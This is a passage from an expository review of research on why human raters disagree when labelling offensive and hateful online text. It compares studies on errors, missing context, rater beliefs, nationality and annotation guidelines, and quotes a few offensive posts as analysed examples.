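Mistakes by raters are probably more common than the sorting suggests. Leonardelli and colleagues tried to exclude careless workers by including a test tweet in every group of five, discarding the group if a worker got it wrong, and dropping anyone who scored below 70% overall. But a careful worker can still occasionally press the wrong button. Suppose this happens 2% of the time on tweets that everyone reads alike. The collection's 4,535 unanimous tweets would then have come from about 5,000 such tweets, of which roughly 460 would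 have received a single stray vote. That would account for about 15% of all 4–1 splits, whereas the linguist found obvious mistakes in only 1%. A stray vote is easier to spot on a tweet about art than on one about Trump, where it looks like a political opinion.

The share of disagreements due to each cause also depends on the material. Sandri and colleagues compare their results with a study of natural language inference, in which disagreement often came from words that the sentence left ambiguous. Even among offensive texts, a collection of chats between friends would probably produce more disagreements about intent and fewer about politics.

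### Different meanings of "ambiguous" and "subjective"

Other researchers divide the causes differently, so percentages from different studies can't be compared directly. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, surveyed research on toxic comments and described more than twenty causes. They distinguish ambiguity caused by missing context from differences in the context that raters infer. For example, a rater who imagines a comment is a reply to a toxic one may judge it more leniently than a rater who imagines a polite conversation.

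This distinction is useful because raters can agree about an unclear text when they all infer the same context, as with the "muppet" message. Researchers who examine only split items miss these cases, so they can measure how often a missing fact contributes to recorded disagreement, but not how often it leads raters to agree on the wrong label.

Zhang and colleagues list both problems under unclear task descriptions, while Sandri and colleagues treat missing information as a feature of the tweet. Either view can be reasonable. A team that could have shown raters the parent comment but didn't can fix the problem by changing the task, but if the author has deleted the thread, better instructions won't recover the missing information.

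*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), based on a literature review and interviews, distinguishes these two situations. It uses "ambiguity" when the instructions contain too little information to determine a label, and "impossibility" when the item itself lacks that information. It suggests improving the instructions or the set of labels for ambiguity, and reprocessing or filtering the data for impossibility. However, it also defines subjectivity broadly enough to include labels that depend on a rater's assumptions. Disagreement between two raters who imagine different speakers could therefore count as subjective, even though one extra fact might end it.

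Zhang and colleagues also separate reducible disagreement, which shrinks as raters get more context, expertise or time, from irreducible disagreement, which stays constant. They consider irreducible disagreement worth recording because it reflects real differences of opinion. But new context can increase disagreement, as in the muppet example.

Several of the causes overlap, and Zhang and colleagues drew a diagram to show where. For example, raters may disagree about a comment that quotes abuse in order to condemn it. Some object to the abusive words whatever the purpose, which is a normative disagreement with those who don't. Others may not notice that the comment is quoting anyone, which makes the disagreement interpretive. Someone classifying the disagreement can't tell from the split vote alone which kind it is. Sandri and colleagues classify reported speech as ambiguity in either case.

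### Sorting by the raters themselves

In the *ToxiREX* project, published in June 2026, the raters sorted their own disagreements, so they had some knowledge of the reasoning behind the labels. Three people labelled each Reddit comment with its thread in view. They first said whether anyone might see the comment as toxic, and later described what it implied, including whom it was about, whether the point was negative and whether it concerned those people's behaviour, nature or circumstances.

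The researchers sorted disagreements for only 47 of the 499 English comments. The raters had already agreed that all 47 had a toxic implication, so the sorting covers disputes about what a comment means, not about whether it is toxic. The three raters split on whether a comment was toxic for nearly half of the English comments, even with the thread in view, but the researchers did not sort those splits by cause.

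For the 47 comments, each rater reread their own answers next to the others' and corrected any mistakes. The raters then sorted the differences, settling some by majority vote and some by discussion. They used five categories:

- An error is a mistake by at least one rater.
- An orthogonal disagreement is one in which the answers differ but are all correct.
- A conditional disagreement follows directly from a disagreement about an earlier question.
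- A subjective disagreement comes from a difference in perspective, and the raters accept each other's answers as reasonable.
- A disjunct disagreement fits none of the other categories, usually because one rater thinks another has misread the comment.

A comment about police violence at a Belgian protest shows how a conditional disagreement arises. One rater thought the writer was comparing the police with the protesters, and the other two saw no comparison. Only the first rater could then answer the form's question about the other side of the comparison. Any disagreement on that question results from the earlier disagreement, so counting both would exaggerate how much the raters differed. The researchers left conditional cases out of their percentages, which removed 25 of the 47 comments from the figures on whom the writer was using as a comparison.

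The next table gives the results for the implication as a whole. A comment with several causes appears in the row for whichever of them is listed last.

| Cause | On its own | Combined with causes higher in the table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disagreement | 4% | – | 4% |
| Error | 6% | – | 6% |
| Orthogonal | 17% | 15% | 32% |
| Subjective | 21% | 15% | 36% |
| Disjunct | 9% | 13% | 21% |

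Everyone had agreed that all 47 comments were toxic, but the three raters gave identical descriptions of only two. People can therefore agree on a label while reading a comment differently. About a third of the comments produced only orthogonal differences, or orthogonal differences and an error. These orthogonal differences resemble Chalmers's verbal disputes, because each rater would accept what the others had written.

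"Subjective" means almost the opposite in *ToxiREX* of what it means in the study by Sandri and colleagues, who use "subjectivity" mainly for differences in beliefs and sensitivity. The *ToxiREX* raters usually chose it when they had interpreted a comment differently. In one comment, the writer says that "they" lie and immediately get mocked, and that this makes Israel look terrible. Two raters thought the criticism was aimed at Israel, and the third thought it was aimed at Israel's supporters. Because the two studies use the term differently, the 36% and the 66% can't be combined into an estimate of normative disagreement.

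The thread didn't prevent these differences of interpretation. It may have reduced them, but no one described the same comments without the thread. Language could also have contributed to the differences, since the three English raters' first languages were Dutch, Persian and Russian.

Raters who sort their own disagreements know more about them than an outside linguist, but they also have a reason to be generous, since calling a colleague's answer a valid alternative is more pleasant than calling it a mistake. They also sorted the disagreements after seeing everyone's answers, and may have justified answers they had originally chosen in haste. With only 47 comments, changing a single decision moves a percentage by about two points.

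As in the study of tweets, many cases had several causes. Among the 47 comments, 20 (43%) combined at least two.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Researchers can ask the same people to label the same items again, which tells them something about the causes of disagreement without guessing at anyone's reasons. Zhang and colleagues knew of no research on how much a person's toxicity labels vary when repeated, but two studies from 2023 measured this for related tasks.

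Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked native German speakers who were fluent in English to label 96 texts, half in English and half in German, as hateful or not hateful. At least two weeks later, the raters labelled the texts again, but half of the texts had switched language. The researchers analysed the answers of the 22 people who passed every attention check.

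On average, these raters gave a text the same label as before 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49). Changing the language didn't cause the inconsistency, since they were slightly less consistent when it stayed the same (72.3%) than when it changed (76.9%). Consistency was no lower for raters who waited longer than two weeks, though there were few of them.

Individual raters varied widely, matching between 20% and 91.6% of their earlier answers. Random labeling would match about half the time, so the rater who matched only 20% may have confused the two answer options in one of the rounds. The other 21 raters averaged about 77%.

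*Consistency is Key* (2023) is an early version of the study behind the 25% figure that Xu and Jurgens cite. It used 50 tweets that the original raters had disagreed about in Leonardelli and colleagues' collection. Sixteen new raters labelled them twice, two weeks apart.

| | Disputed tweets, offensive or not | Texts, hateful or not |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 16 | 22 |
| Items | 50 | 96 |
| A rater's two answers differ | 25.6% | 25.5% |
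| Two raters' answers differ | 31.7% | 35.8% |
| First rate as a share of the second | 81% | 71% |

The last row, calculated from the two above it, gives a rough noise floor. If each rater were compared with an exact copy of themselves instead of with a stranger, disagreement over the tweets would fall only from 31.7% to 25.6%. Lasting differences between people would therefore account for about a fifth of the disagreement over the tweets and about three-tenths of the disagreement over the hateful texts.

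These results are hard to explain if raters' beliefs cause most of the disagreements. Someone with a firm political opinion or a settled dislike of swearing should choose the same label two weeks later. But raters can hold weak opinions, and a person who finds a tweet borderline may label it differently on different days.

Some inconsistency may also arise because raters guess differently about a missing fact the second time they label an item. If so, supplying the fact could make raters agree more with themselves as well as with each other. A simple test would have one group label the items twice with the parent comment and another group label them twice without it. Neither study did this.

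Supervision and training seem to make labellers more consistent. Abercrombie and colleagues mention an earlier project in which experts labelled abuse directed at chatbots under closer supervision and agreed with their own previous answers at a kappa of 0.89. The noise floor of one in four therefore applies to crowdworkers with minimal instructions, not to everyone who labels offensive text.

The second round of votes on the tweets is also a reason for caution about studying only split items. In a 3–2 split, 40% of the pairs of votes match. If all 50 tweets originally split that way, agreement rose from 40% of pairs to 68.3% with the new raters. The new raters came from a different platform, but some of the rise is probably because tweets picked for low agreement tend to score closer to the average when they are rated again. Some of the tweets that Sandri and colleagues sorted may likewise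 have divided their five raters more than they would divide most people.

*Consistency is Key* also uses the two rates to infer causes. It treats an item as subjective if raters disagree with each other but stick to their own answers, and as ambiguous or difficult if they also contradict themselves. It classified 18% of the tweets as subjective, 30% as ambiguous or difficult, and 38% as straightforward. In the remaining 14%, raters agreed with each other more than with themselves, which the paper associates with systematic errors or changing values. These shares depend on the cutoff between high and low agreement, but the 18% for subjectivity is far below the 66% that Sandri and colleagues found in the same collection.

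The researchers tested their method against human judgment. Two postdoctoral researchers read the items and labelled each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their agreement score was only 0.26 for the offensive tweets and even lower for two of the other three tasks. Even after they settled their differences, their labels didn't explain how often raters agreed with each other or with themselves. The team concluded that the experiment did not validate the method. Either the cause of a disagreement can't be inferred from the rates of agreement, or experts can't recognise the cause by reading the text. The second possibility would also cast doubt on the linguist's sorting of the tweets.

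### Using a remedy to identify the cause

If a disagreement ends when raters receive a missing fact, the lack of that fact was probably part of the cause, but the cause is less clear if the disagreement ends after they talk. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann and colleagues had crowdworkers discuss cases on which they disagreed. The cases came from a subjective task, recognising sarcasm, and a more objective one, identifying a relation stated in a sentence. Neither task was about offensive text.

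Whether the workers settled a case depended on how far apart they were at the start, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed it. Discussion also made the answers more accurate, which fits the idea that some disagreements come from oversights or misreadings that another person can point out. However, sarcasm labels are easier to check than offence labels, because the writer either meant the remark sincerely or didn't.

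Raters can reach a unanimous vote through discussion for several reasons, so the vote doesn't show why they had disagreed. One rater may supply a missing fact by explaining a coded term that the others had never seen, another may point out a rule in the guidelines, and a third may give in because everyone else is waiting. Continued disagreement doesn't prove that people hold different values either, because the whole group may lack a fact it needs, as with the audio clips that Bell and colleagues' raters agreed they could not judge.

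Chen and Zhang's *Judgment Sieve* (2023) avoids some of this confusion by adding context to address ambiguity and using deliberation to address disagreement. People rated the toxicity of online comments in one task and the similarity of word pairs in the other, so only the first task involved offensive text.

For the most uncertain 10% of word pairs, ambiguity fell by 21.4%, nearly as much as for comments, but disagreement fell by 22.2%, about twice as much as for comments. This is consistent with people holding firmer views about insults than about word similarity, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

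A simulation gave another reason to match remedies to items. Applying one remedy to every item reduced average uncertainty from one source but increased it from the other, while choosing a remedy for each item reduced both. A moderation team that can afford only one improvement could therefore make matters worse by showing longer threads to raters who already understand the message but disagree about the rules.

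Researchers could test the linguist's sorting the same way, by having new raters label tweets from each of Sandri and colleagues' classes, some with the thread and some without. If the sorting is right, the thread should reduce disagreement mainly for tweets with missing information and tweets whose sarcasm it reveals. If it reduces disagreement just as much for tweets such as "U r going to jail", the linguist mistook a missing fact for a difference in values.

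## Disagreement that remains when the context is known

Raters who have read a whole conversation still disagree about parts of it, even after weeks of training. In *Introducing CAD*, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) had twelve trained raters label about 25,000 Reddit posts and comments for the Contextual Abuse Dataset. The raters read each thread in order, so they knew what came before each comment. Two raters labelled each comment independently, using six main categories.

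Overall, the raters reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.583. Agreement was lowest, at 0.267, for counter speech, in which someone challenges another person's abuse. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often a second rater chose a category when the first had chosen it, assuming that raters used each category as often as it appears in the final labels.

| Category | Share of final labels | Kappa | Second rater agrees |
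|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 79.8% | 0.58 | 91% |
| Abuse of an identity, such as a race or religion | 9.9% | 0.42 or 0.50 (the paper gives both) | 48% or 55% |
| Abuse of an affiliation, such as a political party | 5.0% | 0.45 | 48% |
| Abuse of a particular person | 4.0% | 0.51 | 53% |
| Counter speech | 0.8% | 0.27 | 27% |
| Slurs used without hate | 0.5% | 0.75 | 76% |

The raters then discussed every disagreement with an expert, referring to a written codebook, until they agreed on a label. Afterwards the expert reviewed all the labels for consistency.

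These kappas don't measure how much people's standards differ. Two raters who both object to an insult about Catholic Democrats may disagree only about whether it attacks an identity or an affiliation, but the overall kappa counts that as a full disagreement. The raters also applied the codebook's standard instead of their own, so many of their disagreements probably came from errors or gaps in the rules.

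Raters also disagreed about what comments meant. People who write "Orange man bad" are usually mocking Donald Trump's critics, though the phrase looks like an attack on Trump himself. A rater could read the entire thread and not know that. Of the eleven raters who described themselves, seven were British and one was American. A rater who missed abuse early in a thread would also misjudge later comments that depended on it.

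Counter speech shows how hard it can be to use context. As with counter-hate in the Reddit study, raters always needed the earlier messages to recognise it, and it was so rare that they had little practice. The researchers had raters judge slurs used without hate from the comment alone, and agreement was highest for that category. The low kappa for counter speech may therefore reflect raters' trouble working out which side a writer was on.

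Raters recorded whether they had needed the earlier messages to choose a label, and they had for 1,346 of the 5,190 abusive labels (26%). *Graphically Speaking* (2025), a later paper on abuse classification, puts the share at one-third, which is higher than the published counts support. Vidgen and colleagues don't report agreement separately for comments that needed context and comments that didn't. Nobody labelled the comments without their threads, so we can't tell from the kappas how much disagreement the threads removed.

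### Beliefs that predict ratings

If raters disagree because they hold different standards, their beliefs should predict their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words that don't refer to any group. The offensiveness score was the average of how offensive the post seemed to the rater and how offensive the rater thought it could seem to anyone. Raters also said how racist each post was.

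The table shows how strongly each attitude correlated with people's average ratings. A dash means that the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts: offensive | Anti-Black posts: racist | Posts with swearing: offensive | African American English: racist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | – | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
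| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.17 | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | −0.24 | 0.25 | – |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.11 | – |

A correlation of −0.51 means that racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts. For ratings of racism, the figure is 33%. The percentages for different attitudes can't be added, because the attitudes overlap a good deal. For example, people who scored high on racist beliefs usually scored low on the belief that hate speech is harmful (a correlation of −0.71).

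In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Raters with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive and less racist. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and the difference in racism ratings was especially large for posts containing the n-word ending in "-a".

Both studies leave it unclear how beliefs affect ratings, because raters saw each post on its own. A belief could change the situation a rater imagines as well as the standard they apply to it. One of the anti-Black posts reads, "Going to Africa. Hope I don't get AIDS. Just kidding. I'm white!" The writer may be sneering at Africans or making fun of White people who think like this. Suppose every rater would object to the sneer and none to the mockery. If 90% of one group and 50% of another guess that the post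 is a sneer, the shares who object will differ by 40 percentage points even though everyone has the same standard.

Some of the attitudes are also partly beliefs about facts. The questionnaire on racist beliefs includes a question about whether discrimination against racial minorities is still a problem in the United States, and the one on hate speech includes a question about whether offensive language encourages discrimination. Two raters could understand a post in the same way and care equally about its victims, but disagree because only one of them expects it to do any harm. Their disagreement is neither interpretive nor purely normative, and showing them the rest of the conversation probably wouldn't resolve it.

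The posts with swearing are better evidence of different standards, because raters have less to guess about. For example, "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they f***ing hurt" doesn't insult anyone, whoever wrote it. People with traditional values found such posts more offensive, presumably because they dislike swearing, but traditional values account for only about 6% of the variation in these ratings. The much stronger correlations come from the anti-Black posts, some of which raters could have understood in different ways.

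Researchers could separate the two effects by telling some raters that the Africa post was sincere and others that it was a parody. If raters' racist beliefs predicted their ratings just as well within each group, different guesses about sincerity could not explain the correlation.

### Raters in different countries

People in different countries may also have different standards. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) asked people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label 1,580 posts as hateful or not. Five people in each country labelled each post, after reading a definition and examples. The majority label was the same in all five countries for only 56.2% of posts.

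Most of this disagreement would have occurred without any national differences. On average, the majority labels of two countries matched for 78.8% of posts. When the researchers instead drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 votes, regardless of nationality, the groups' majority labels matched for 81% of posts. Nationality therefore accounts for only about two of the 21 percentage points of disagreement between countries.

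The gap is too large to be due to chance, and some pairs of countries differed more than others. Australia and the United Kingdom agreed on 83.7% of posts, while Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0%. But raters in Singapore and South Africa also agreed least with others in their own country (alphas of 0.34 and 0.35), which makes their majority labels less reliable. The researchers also recruited raters in these two countries through different platforms.

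Nationality can affect what people know as well as what they tolerate. One post asks why "they" planted trees in Harlem and answers, "For free public transit." This is a racist joke comparing Black people to monkeys. South Africa was the only country where most raters didn't label it hateful, perhaps because some of them didn't know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood in New York.

Two of the researchers sorted 400 of the disputed posts by likely cause, using Sandri and colleagues' classes. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, whereas Sandri and colleagues had found far more subjectivity than ambiguity. As in that study, the two researchers inferred the raters' reasons from the text.

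Raters from the same part of the world don't necessarily agree either. For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues had 4,309 people from 21 countries rate the offensiveness of 4,554 English comments, many of which had already divided earlier raters. Agreement coefficients ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within the eight world regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 between them, so sharing a region made very little difference. The researchers also sorted people into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. Agreement within those groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, so people with similar moral values didn't reliably give similar ratings.

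Raters saw each comment without its conversation and could say that they didn't understand it. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said so for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. Since North Americans seem unlikely to have had more trouble with English comments, they may have been more willing to admit that they didn't understand, while people elsewhere guessed. If so, some of the differences between regions come from how people deal with missing information.

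### The same tweets under different instructions

Detailed instructions can raise agreement sharply without adding any context. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, which introduced the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive labelling. They randomly assigned 60 people in the UK to three equal groups and gave every group the same 200 tweets. Earlier raters had labelled half the tweets hateful and half not hateful, always by two votes to one.

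| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters with detailed guidelines disagreed in about 6% of cases, while those who gave their personal opinions disagreed in 26%. In the YouTube experiment, by contrast, adding the thread barely changed how often raters disagreed. The figures in the table imply that the less common label received about a fifth of the votes in every group, so label frequencies don't explain the rise in kappa.

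The short definition counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group or its members. Raters who used it still had to decide what "abusive" meant, and they disagreed about largely the same tweets as the raters who gave their personal opinions.

Raters in the third group could agree on a label without agreeing about the tweet. Röttger and colleagues had told them to disregard their personal opinions, so someone who saw nothing wrong with a tweet could still label it hateful because it met the criteria. The researchers didn't ask these raters for their own views, but since they had assigned people to groups at random, the raters would probably have disagreed about as often as those in the first group.

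Guidelines can also stop raters from disagreeing about interpretation without supplying the missing fact, for example by requiring them to assume the speaker is a stranger or to ignore who is speaking. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 26% came from different guesses and how much from different standards.

Two raters may choose the same label for different reasons. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters don't usually record which guideline they relied on, and proposes storing it with each label. This would show whether the raters had applied the same guideline, but not whether they agreed with it.

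### Offensive to whom?

A vague question can make an item underspecified even if the message is clear. If raters are asked only whether a post is offensive, they have to decide whose reaction matters. One may answer for themselves and another for the person the post addresses. They could disagree on the label even if they agree about who would be offended.

Sap and colleagues asked raters separately how offensive a post was to them and how offensive it could be to "anyone". The two answers correlated at 0.86 across all posts, but at only 0.70 for posts with swearing. Some raters who don't mind swearing presumably recognise that other people do. The researchers combined the two answers into one score, so their main results don't show whether raters' beliefs affect their own reactions more than their guesses about other people's.

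Making the question clearer doesn't guarantee agreement. Röttger and colleagues told their first group to give their own opinions and disregard other people's, but agreement was still low, with a kappa of only 0.20. In one sense, these raters weren't contradicting each other, because "hateful to me" and "not hateful to me" can both be true. This would be a verbal dispute on Chalmers's account, although the raters did react differently.

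### Would enough detail settle it?

One view is that most disagreements about offensive text would fade if raters knew enough about each case. Most experiments add one or two kinds of information, such as the parent comment or the speaker's race, but someone who witnesses an insult in person may know the speaker, the tone, the setting and years of history between the people involved. People who argue about racist jokes or swearing in general may also be picturing different cases. Few would defend shouting abuse at a grieving stranger or object to two old friends swearing at each other in private. If disagreements usually come from picturing different cases, a full description should remove most of them. The rewritten inference items, such as the one about the married couple, show that removing an ambiguity can have a large effect.

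Perspectivists argue that differences between raters are a finding in themselves, and that researchers should preserve them instead of reducing the votes to one correct label. Davani and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Basile and co-workers, who argue that disagreement is a source of information even on objective tasks. The argument is especially persuasive for offensive text. More context can correct a rater who is wrong about who sent a message, but if two people understand a slur in the same way and it hurts only one of them, neither has made a mistake. A majority vote records the more common reaction and can easily hide the reaction of a minority that the slur targets. Even members of communities that have reclaimed a slur often disagreed about its use when researchers told them the author's group.

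Perspectivists need to tell sincere differences of opinion from mistakes. Röttger and colleagues point out that this is difficult when there is no correct label to compare with. They also estimate that researchers may need dozens or hundreds of raters per post to represent a population's views. They consider neither descriptive nor prescriptive labelling better in itself.

Having raters label the same text twice can help to identify mistakes. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), a study of abuse directed at chatbots, raters relabelled 10% of the data. Their severity ratings matched their own earlier ratings fairly well (a weighted kappa of 0.79) but matched each other's much less closely (alphas of 0.42 to 0.46). Kappa and alpha are different measures, but a gap this large suggests lasting differences between raters. The raters may have had different standards, although someone who always assumes the worst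 about a speaker, or who avoids the top of the scale, would also be consistent.

The YouTube result is a problem for the view that context would settle most disagreements. Defenders of this view can reply that even a whole thread leaves out something important, such as the writer's intention. They may be right, but if they can give the same reply after every experiment, no result could count against their view.

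The claim that missing context causes disagreement can be tested only if its proponents say beforehand which facts count as context. If context includes a rater's upbringing, politics and past experience of a word, it will differ between any two people, so every disagreement will involve a difference in context by definition. Limiting context to facts about the act of speaking avoids this problem, because it excludes facts about the rater and general questions such as whether hate speech leads to discrimination.

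Researchers can't assume that people already share such a definition. For *COBIAS* (2024), a project on tests of bias in language models, raters judged whether context was relevant to particular statements, and their agreement was slightly below chance (kappa −0.08). One rater said "yes" for 95.8% of the statements, far more often than the others. The researchers interviewed the raters, who turned out to have different ideas of what context was.

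Researchers with an agreed list of facts could give raters short scenarios that state every fact on the list, then check that the raters have understood them. They could also ask whether any other fact about the act of speaking would change a rater's label. If raters who agree on all these facts still label the remark differently, and none can name another fact that would matter, missing context is a poor explanation for their disagreement. To find out whether the disagreement is normative, researchers would also need to ask what harm each rater expects the remark to cause.

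The speaker's intention is the hardest fact to state neutrally. Raters who read that a man wanted to degrade a colleague have almost been told which label to choose. If they read instead that he wanted his friends to laugh at her accent, they know his aim but still have to judge it.

Perspectivists should also say what would prove them wrong. If every split vote counts as a difference in perspective, slips and misread sarcasm count too. A perspectivist could predict that raters will give the same label again weeks later and keep it when they learn more about the post. If South African raters changed their votes on the Harlem joke after reading one sentence about the neighbourhood, they would have voted as they first did because they didn't know about Harlem, not because they were more tolerant of racist jokes.
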